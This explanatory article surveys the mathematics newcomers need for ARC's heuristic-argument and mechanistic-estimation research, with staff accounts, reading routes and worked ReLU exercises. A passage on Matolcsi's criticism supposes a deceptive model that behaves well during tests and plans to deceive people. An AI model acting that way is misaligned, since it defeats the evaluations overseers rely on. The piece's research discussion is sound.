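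2. A better method starts with the (9!)⁹ grids in which every box is valid. In those grids, any given row or column is valid with a probability of about 1 in 353. Treating these 18 conditions as independent gives about 15,000 grids.

The true number is about 7 × 10²¹, so even the second estimate is far too low. Part of the error comes from counting redundant conditions. Three valid boxes side by side contain each digit exactly three times, so if two of the rows that run across them are valid, the third must be too. The same is true of columns. Only 12 of the 18 conditions therefore need to be counted, which raises the estimate to about 3 × 10¹⁹.

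Wu gained machine learning experience by running experiments with Hilton, who had already worked on language models at OpenAI. In his talk on low probability estimation, Hilton says that they used small language models and gave each method about as much computing time as 100,000 runs would take. They had to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They first tried to describe a model's outputs with a Gaussian distribution, but it was inaccurate for extreme values, which matter most for rare events.

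They kept one useful part of that attempt. They split the values from the model's final layer into two parts, then combined the first part from each run with the second part from every other run, as if the two were independent. With 1,000 runs, this gives about a million combinations, and a sorting method avoided having to check each one. This method beat ordinary sampling but not the best competing method.

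In a later experiment, Wu trained small networks to be as accurate as possible on a simple task. A network's answer is whichever option gets the highest score, so a tiny change to its weights almost never changes its answer to a given question. Accuracy measured on a sample therefore doesn't show how to adjust the weights. Wu instead estimated the accuracy from the network's structure and used that estimate to improve the network further than the standard training method could. He considers this the first compelling case of such an estimator outperforming traditional machine learning.

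Wu also had help from several language models, which he thanks for writing large amounts of research code, making plots and answering his questions. A theorist with less programming experience could use the models the same way, but would still have to judge whether an experiment was a fair test.

### How supervision worked

In 2023, the Alignment Research Center described having two check-ins a week, and the whole team also met once a week. If the check-ins have continued at that rate, a visitor on a ten-week stay would have about 20 of them.

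MATS describes the schedule of the fellows whom ARC supervises in more detail. Each fellow meets a mentor at least once a week for an hour, and two or three hours a week is not uncommon. A typical fellow spends about a quarter of the time working with other researchers or learning about their research. That is about ten hours in a 40-hour week, so fellows probably learn at least as much from colleagues as from their mentors. Most work on several projects, and some have more than one mentor.

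These arrangements should help fellows fill gaps in their mathematics, because they can ask somebody who knows the technique they lack. But these are plans, and no fellow from ARC's stream appears to have published an account of how well they worked. Lecomte and Robinson don't seem to have described how they learned either. ARC has recorded what visitors such as Jiawei Li and Jacob Stavrianos worked on, but not how they prepared for it. None of the first-person accounts mentions a course or a reading list.

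The office may help people learn about the rest of AI safety. The visiting physicist was told that 15 to 20 safety organisations shared the building, and sat at different tables to meet as many people as possible.

### When the aims did not make sense

Dmitry Vaintrob spent about three months on a work trial at ARC in spring 2024. In *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* (2025), he writes that he liked his colleagues and much of their research, but couldn't see why one theory should cover both proofs and statistical guesses. He thought that logic and statistics both applied to twin primes, an example ARC often used, without having any deeper connection. He compared this to DNA, which interests both chemists and information theorists, although nobody concludes that chemistry and information theory must be parts of a single theory.

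He asked people at ARC to explain and left unconvinced. About a year later, a conversation with Scott Aaronson changed his mind. He had been missing the role of the no-coincidence principle. Several people at ARC had told him about it, and he thinks Christiano had described its formal setting to him, but he hadn't understood why the principle was important.

An example similar to Vaintrob's shows the connection. Suppose a circuit has 20 input bits and 5 output bits, and never outputs five zeros. A random function would have this property with a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁴⁴⁵⁸. If a circuit has it, there are at least two kinds of possible reason:

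- **A logical reason:** the final step of the circuit may always set the last output bit to 1, which proves that the output is never all zeros.
- **A partly statistical reason:** the last output bit may depend on only three of the inputs. Those inputs have eight possible settings, so the chance that the bit is 1 for all of them is 1 in 256.

A complete account of why circuits have such properties must include both kinds of reason. Vaintrob now thinks this class of problems is interesting, though he still doubts that the theory can overcome the hardest obstacles from logic and cryptography.

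Vaintrob isn't sure why Aaronson succeeded where ARC had failed. He suspects it helped that they shared a mathematical language and that he respected Aaronson too much to expect him to hold silly views. He also thinks twin primes are a poor introduction for mathematicians in particular, because the serious results about them, such as the proof of bounded gaps, don't fit the kind of reasoning ARC has in mind. If he is right, knowing more mathematics could make ARC's aims harder to understand.

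David Matolcsi had more time to learn the aims, since he worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. He noticed that ARC had not written down many of its main questions, so potential applicants knew little about them. Soon after joining, he offered to write public explanations. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he says he could never describe the plans in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu. He kept postponing the project until he understood their thinking better, and published his explanations only after leaving.

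Matolcsi worried most about which facts need an explanation. Given the word "Barack", a language model will usually continue with "Obama". This is because of world history rather than anything in the network, so ARC would have to accept it as a brute fact. But ARC could not accept "the model behaves well when we ask it to" in the same way, because a deceptive model would also behave well during tests. Matolcsi didn't know how ARC would tell the two cases apart.

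He thought that an automated search for explanations could also waste effort. A model might contain the facts that apples fall and the Moon orbits the Earth, but not the fact that gravity explains both. The search could spend its time rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model doesn't use, and never reach the part of the model that produces plans to deceive people.

ARC had not yet worked out some of what Matolcsi failed to learn. In a 2026 reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote that it hadn't really had a clear view in 2025 of what needs an explanation. ARC now thinks that everything a pure computation does needs one, and that only facts about the input data may come from observation. For example, ARC should be able to use a chess model's structure to estimate how much losing a queen reduces the model's chance of winning against a given opponent,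 more accurately than by playing out games.

Matolcsi's criticism also changed the mind of another ARC researcher, who had hoped to make progress on explaining neural networks before dealing with brute facts about the world. After discussing the criticism with others, this researcher agreed that no realistic use in alignment could avoid brute facts, and that ARC should work on both problems in parallel to some extent.

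The visiting physicist felt able to explain ARC's aims after two weeks, while Vaintrob was still confused after three months and Matolcsi after 15. This doesn't show that physicists learn faster, because by December 2025 ARC had a more concrete goal and a good written explanation of it. The physicist also only needed to understand the aims well enough to work on a few chosen problems, whereas Matolcsi was trying to satisfy the two people who understood the agenda most fully.

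Experienced staff have such gaps too. In June 2026, Winer wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that the most neglected part of its agenda was the question of what to align a model to. He hoped to learn enough to start working on it seriously.

### Why people left

Matolcsi left because he no longer believed in the agenda. He put the chance of the full plan working at about 0%, while his colleagues usually said 10 to 20%. He compared the project to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool (studying tiny networks) and another building a road in New York (discussing how to use heuristic arguments that did not yet exist).

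He also doubted that every mathematical fact has a simple explanation. The Hadamard conjecture says that for every multiple of four, there is a square grid of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but Matolcsi and his colleagues could find no simple argument for it. ARC therefore had to believe that the conjecture was false or that everyone had missed the explanation, which he thought was an awkward basis for an alignment plan. He still thought ARC might discover some useful technique along the way.

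Vaintrob doesn't say whether ARC offered him a job after his trial. By April 2025 he was working with another group, PIBBSS, on renormalization, a set of methods physicists use to describe complicated systems more simply. He calls it a cousin of heuristic arguments, so he was still working on a subject close to ARC's despite his disagreement with ARC.

Neither Neyman nor Robinson appears to have given a public reason for leaving, so there are no grounds for thinking either found the work a poor fit. ARC has not published how many visitors it asked to stay or how many of them declined.

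## What mathematics does a newcomer need now?

The accounts that newcomers to ARC have published don't include reading lists, so the research itself is the best guide to the mathematics. Four texts contain most of the ideas. A reader who did well in second-year university courses in linear algebra and probability can follow the main argument of each. The proofs require more mathematics, from fields that vary by text.

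| Text | Needed for the main argument | Needed only for proofs or details | Explained in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues (2022) | Probabilities, averages, logarithms, remainders | Cumulants, for one appendix; a little complexity theory | The presumption of independence, heuristic estimators, Boolean circuits |
| *Competing with sampling* (2025) | Averages, variances, asymptotic notation, statements with several quantifiers | Hermite polynomials and tensors, for the sketches of solutions | The matching sampling principle, an informal idea of "mechanistic" |
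| *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) | Eigenvectors and orthogonal projection, for functions as well as lists of numbers | Gelfand pairs, Fourier analysis of Boolean functions, random walks | Deduction–projection estimators, how to choose what to discard |
| Wu and colleagues (2026) | Gaussian vectors, covariance matrices, asymptotic notation | Set partitions, symmetric tensors, spherical harmonics | Cumulants, Hermite expansions, diagrams, short pseudocode |

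### The common core

The 2022 paper requires the least. A good test is its treatment of Fermat's equation for fourth powers, a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴. The presumption of independence gives a 2.8% chance of a solution, and Christiano and colleagues then correct this estimate four times:

1. There is no solution with a = 6 and b no larger than 6, which lowers the estimate to 2.3%.
2. Multiplying a, b and c by the same number turns one solution into another, so only solutions without a common factor count as new. The estimate falls to 1.4%.
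3. Fourth powers, and sums of the form a⁴ + b⁴, are both more common near the bottom of the range than near the top. The estimate rises to 1.7%.
4. Every fourth power leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5, so the two kinds of number coincide more often than chance would suggest. The estimate rises to 2.2%.

These corrections take fractions, remainders and one integral. Anybody who can follow them has enough mathematics for the body of the paper.

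*Competing with sampling* contains little calculation, but its central statement is hard to read because it has several quantifiers ("for every" and "there exists") whose order matters. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) first fixes a kind of network and chooses an estimator for it. An opponent may then choose any weights, ARC answers with an explanation, and the opponent chooses the tolerance ε last. ARC therefore cannot tailor the estimator to one particular network, or the explanation to one particular tolerance. Readers put off by the formulas can start with *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, a more intuitive account that Wilson Wu reviewed.

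The post on random products depends on linear algebra. Its main problem is to replace a function g with a simpler one while keeping the average of f × g accurate, where f is random and we know only its distribution. For example, suppose each function is just two numbers, with g = (1, 2), and the two components of f are uncorrelated, with average squares of 4 and 0.25. We want to estimate f₁g₁ + f₂g₂ but may keep only one component of g.

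We should keep the first component of g, even though the second is larger, because f is usually much larger in the first direction. Dropping the first component gives an average squared error of 4 × 1² = 4, while dropping the second gives 0.25 × 2² = 1. For functions, the researchers find the directions in which f tends to be largest by calculating eigenvectors, and they project g onto those.

Asymptotic notation describes how the number of operations grows and leaves out constant factors, so O(n²) means growth at most in proportion to n². A newcomer needs to notice which quantities are treated as constants. The faster version of cumulant propagation saves a factor of n, the network's width, but Wu and colleagues treat the number of layers as a constant. The basic version's operation count grows in proportion to depth, and the faster version's grows in proportion to depth squared. For third-order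 cumulants at width 256, the faster version is slower than the basic one beyond about 27 hidden layers, judging by the two largest terms in their operation counts.

### The mathematics that depends on the project

Wu and colleagues define cumulants and Hermite expansions in a short section near the start of the 2026 paper, so a newcomer does not need to know either beforehand. The proofs are in a long technical supplement, which opens with an overview and then analyses a simplified algorithm that works only for polynomial activation functions. This analysis is the best place to begin because it needs no Hermite expansions. The argument uses induction on the network's layers to show that the higher cumulants and the errors both stay small.

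The notes on random products use more specialised subjects, but some cases are simple enough for an exercise. The permanent of an n × n grid is the sum of n! products, each taking one entry from every row and column. If the entries are random +1s and −1s, any two of these products are uncorrelated, so the average product is typically about 1/√(n!) away from zero. Always estimating zero is therefore as accurate as sampling about n! products, or 3.6 million for n = 10. This shortcut fails for random 0s and 1s because the products are correlated, which is why *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* concentrates on that case.

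For networks with a trained last layer, the Alignment Research Center uses different tools, namely tensors (tables of numbers that can have more than two dimensions) and sums over many ways of joining them together. Its researchers would also like to estimate the average output of random recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly. Recurrent networks can simulate any computer program, so knowing the theory of computation would help anyone working on them.

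Cryptography can also matter. Hilton suggests that the advice for a trained network might describe a structured distribution from which its weights look like a random draw, which would amount to compressing the weights. One problem he sees is that a network might first apply a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but hard to reverse, to its own weights. The useful advice might then describe the function's output instead of the weights.

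A fellow would not need to study all of this in advance. According to George Robinson's MATS page, he will discuss a few projects with each fellow and let them try several, and he expects them to be working almost entirely on one problem by the third week. It makes sense to learn the common core before arriving and the specialised mathematics after choosing a problem.

### Three routes

A computer scientist probably knows asymptotic notation and circuits and is used to working with quantifiers, but may have worked mostly with bits rather than continuous variables. Ryan O'Donnell's *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2014) fills this gap by starting with functions of bits and later introducing Gaussian variables and Hermite polynomials as their continuous counterpart. Peter McCullagh's *Tensor Methods in Statistics* (1987) includes the rule for cumulants of products, on which ARC's diagrams depend.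 This reader could start with *Competing with sampling* and then read the post on random products.

A pure mathematician will usually find the linear algebra and the quantifiers easy, and an algebraist may already know some representation theory. The likely gaps are neural networks and the habit of counting an algorithm's steps. Simon Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning* (2023) explains how networks work and how to train them. Sanjeev Arora and Boaz Barak's *Computational Complexity* (2009) covers running times, circuits, randomised algorithms and the difficulty of computing permanents. The 2022 paper is a good starting point because its examples come from familiar mathematics. The network paper's proofs use the decomposition into spherical harmonics, which is covered in the first chapter of a book that Wu and colleagues cite, Feng Dai and Yuan Xu's *Approximation Theory and Harmonic Analysis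 on Spheres and Balls* (2013).

A physicist can start with the 2026 network paper, since Gaussian integrals, cumulants and sums over diagrams are all standard in statistical physics. What physicists more often lack is training in running times and worst cases, for which Arora and Barak's book is again suitable. Two differences in convention could cause mistakes:

- **Hermite polynomials:** the second one is z² − 1 in ARC's work, but 4z² − 2 in most quantum mechanics courses.
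- **Averages:** *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* mostly describes averages over random weights, whereas ARC keeps the weights fixed.

Anyone who plans to run experiments also needs some practical machine learning. Jacob Hilton published a free deep learning curriculum of papers and exercises for people who already know the basics. It is unclear whether he still maintains it. A record at Ecosyste.ms' *jacobhilton / deep_learning_curriculum*, from around May 2024, shows the last change five months earlier. The exercises on fundamentals should still be useful, but a newcomer would do better with another source for current models. Hilton's talk on low probability estimation introduces the research itself in about half an hour of prepared material.

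### A first exercise

Consider a network with two hidden ReLU units. Their incoming weight vectors have lengths 1 and 2, and their output weights are 3 and −1. The inputs are independent standard Gaussian variables. We want to find the network's average output without running it on any inputs.

1. Each unit first takes a weighted sum of Gaussian inputs. Such a sum is Gaussian too, with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the length of the weight vector, so the two standard deviations are 1 and 2.
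2. For a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s, the average after ReLU is s/√(2π), or 0.3989s. The two units therefore average 0.3989 and 0.7979.
3. The output is 3 times the first unit minus the second, so its average is 0.3989 × (3 × 1 − 1 × 2) = 0.3989.

The answer is exact and does not depend on the angle between the two weight vectors. That angle determines how strongly the units are correlated, but the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the parts are correlated. Sampling is much slower here. If the weight vectors are perpendicular, the output has a variance of 4.43, so sampling would need about 44,000 runs for a typical error of 0.01.

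Now suppose the output passes through another ReLU, as it would in a network with a second hidden layer. The angle suddenly matters:

| Angle between the weight vectors | Average before the second ReLU | Average after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| 90° | 0.399 | 0.919 |
| 180° | 0.399 | 1.197 |

The first and last rows are easy to check by hand. At 0° the second unit always equals twice the first, so the output is 3 − 2 = 1 times the first unit. This is never negative, so the second ReLU changes nothing. At 180° only one unit is active at a time. The second ReLU removes the negative outputs and leaves 3 times the first unit, which averages 3 × 0.3989.

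The exact method fails because step 2 requires a Gaussian, and the value entering the second ReLU is not Gaussian. At 90°, for example, both units are off a quarter of the time, which makes this value exactly zero, whereas a Gaussian with any spread is almost never exactly zero. Computing the exact average would require the value's whole distribution, which becomes more complicated with every layer. Wu and colleagues likewise note that their procedures are exact with one hidden layer but only approximate with more.

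The natural next step is their pseudocode for two simple versions of cumulant propagation, each less than a page long. Both treat the value entering each ReLU as Gaussian. Mean propagation tracks the mean of every neuron but only one average variance for each layer, while covariance propagation tracks every variance and covariance. A newcomer can work through both by hand for the 90° case. Mean propagation gives 1.375, which is 50% too high, and covariance propagation gives 1.054, which is 15% too high. The remaining error comes from the Gaussian assumption, which is poor when only two units feed the next one and much better when 256 do.

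ARC has also published Python code for its algorithms in the GitHub repository mlp_kprop. For four hidden layers of width 256, covariance propagation takes roughly 470 million arithmetic operations, few enough for a laptop. A newcomer could run it on random networks of several widths and compare the estimates with those from a long sampling run. Doubling the width should cut the squared error to about a quarter. Wu and colleagues list the lines to remove from the pseudocode so that it no longer calculates variances separately. Removing them and watching the error stop falling is a good way to understand what they are for.

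The last question, which needs no code, is why the researchers added random constants, called biases, to their networks with tanh activations. Without biases, reversing the sign of every input would reverse the sign of every output, so the average output would always be zero and there would be nothing to estimate.

### When AI can supply the proof

AI systems have reduced the need for researchers to prove exactly stated results themselves. In 2026 Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture on which ARC's researchers had spent about a person-year. The change mostly affects the third column of the table above. Somebody who needs a fact about symmetric tensors can now ask a model to prove it and confirm the result with the proof checker Lean, without first reading a book on harmonic analysis.

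It has much less effect on the common core. Lean can confirm that a statement follows from the axioms, but a person still has to decide whether it is the statement they wanted. ARC's researchers could see that their refuted conjecture poorly captured the meaning of "mechanistic" only because they understood the sampling methods that also met the conjecture's condition.

A similar question remains open in the 2026 paper. For activations such as GELU, the algorithm needs the average of a function of one Gaussian variable. The researchers estimate it with a weighted average of the function's values at 100 fixed points. Wu and colleagues concede that this is arguably not a mechanistic method, and they leave the issue for later. A proof that the method is accurate would not settle whether it is mechanistic. It could be seen as just sampling with carefully chosen points, or as using structure,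 because it is accurate only for functions that are smooth enough. A newcomer needs some mathematics to form an opinion on this, even if an AI model writes all the proofs.

There is little direct evidence about how much mathematics people need when they work with AI tools. The contest entrant who relied mostly on these tools thought a more physical understanding might have helped, but that is only one person's impression. Alpöge and the researchers at ARC were already trained mathematicians or scientists, so their experience doesn't show what someone without that training could achieve.

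The safest plan for a newcomer is probably to spend less time memorising advanced techniques and more time working out small cases whose answers can be checked. Suppose a model produces a formula for the average after the second ReLU that contains only the lengths of the weight vectors. Someone who has worked out the cases where the vectors are 0° and 180° apart will know at once that the formula is wrong, because the average also depends on the angle between them.
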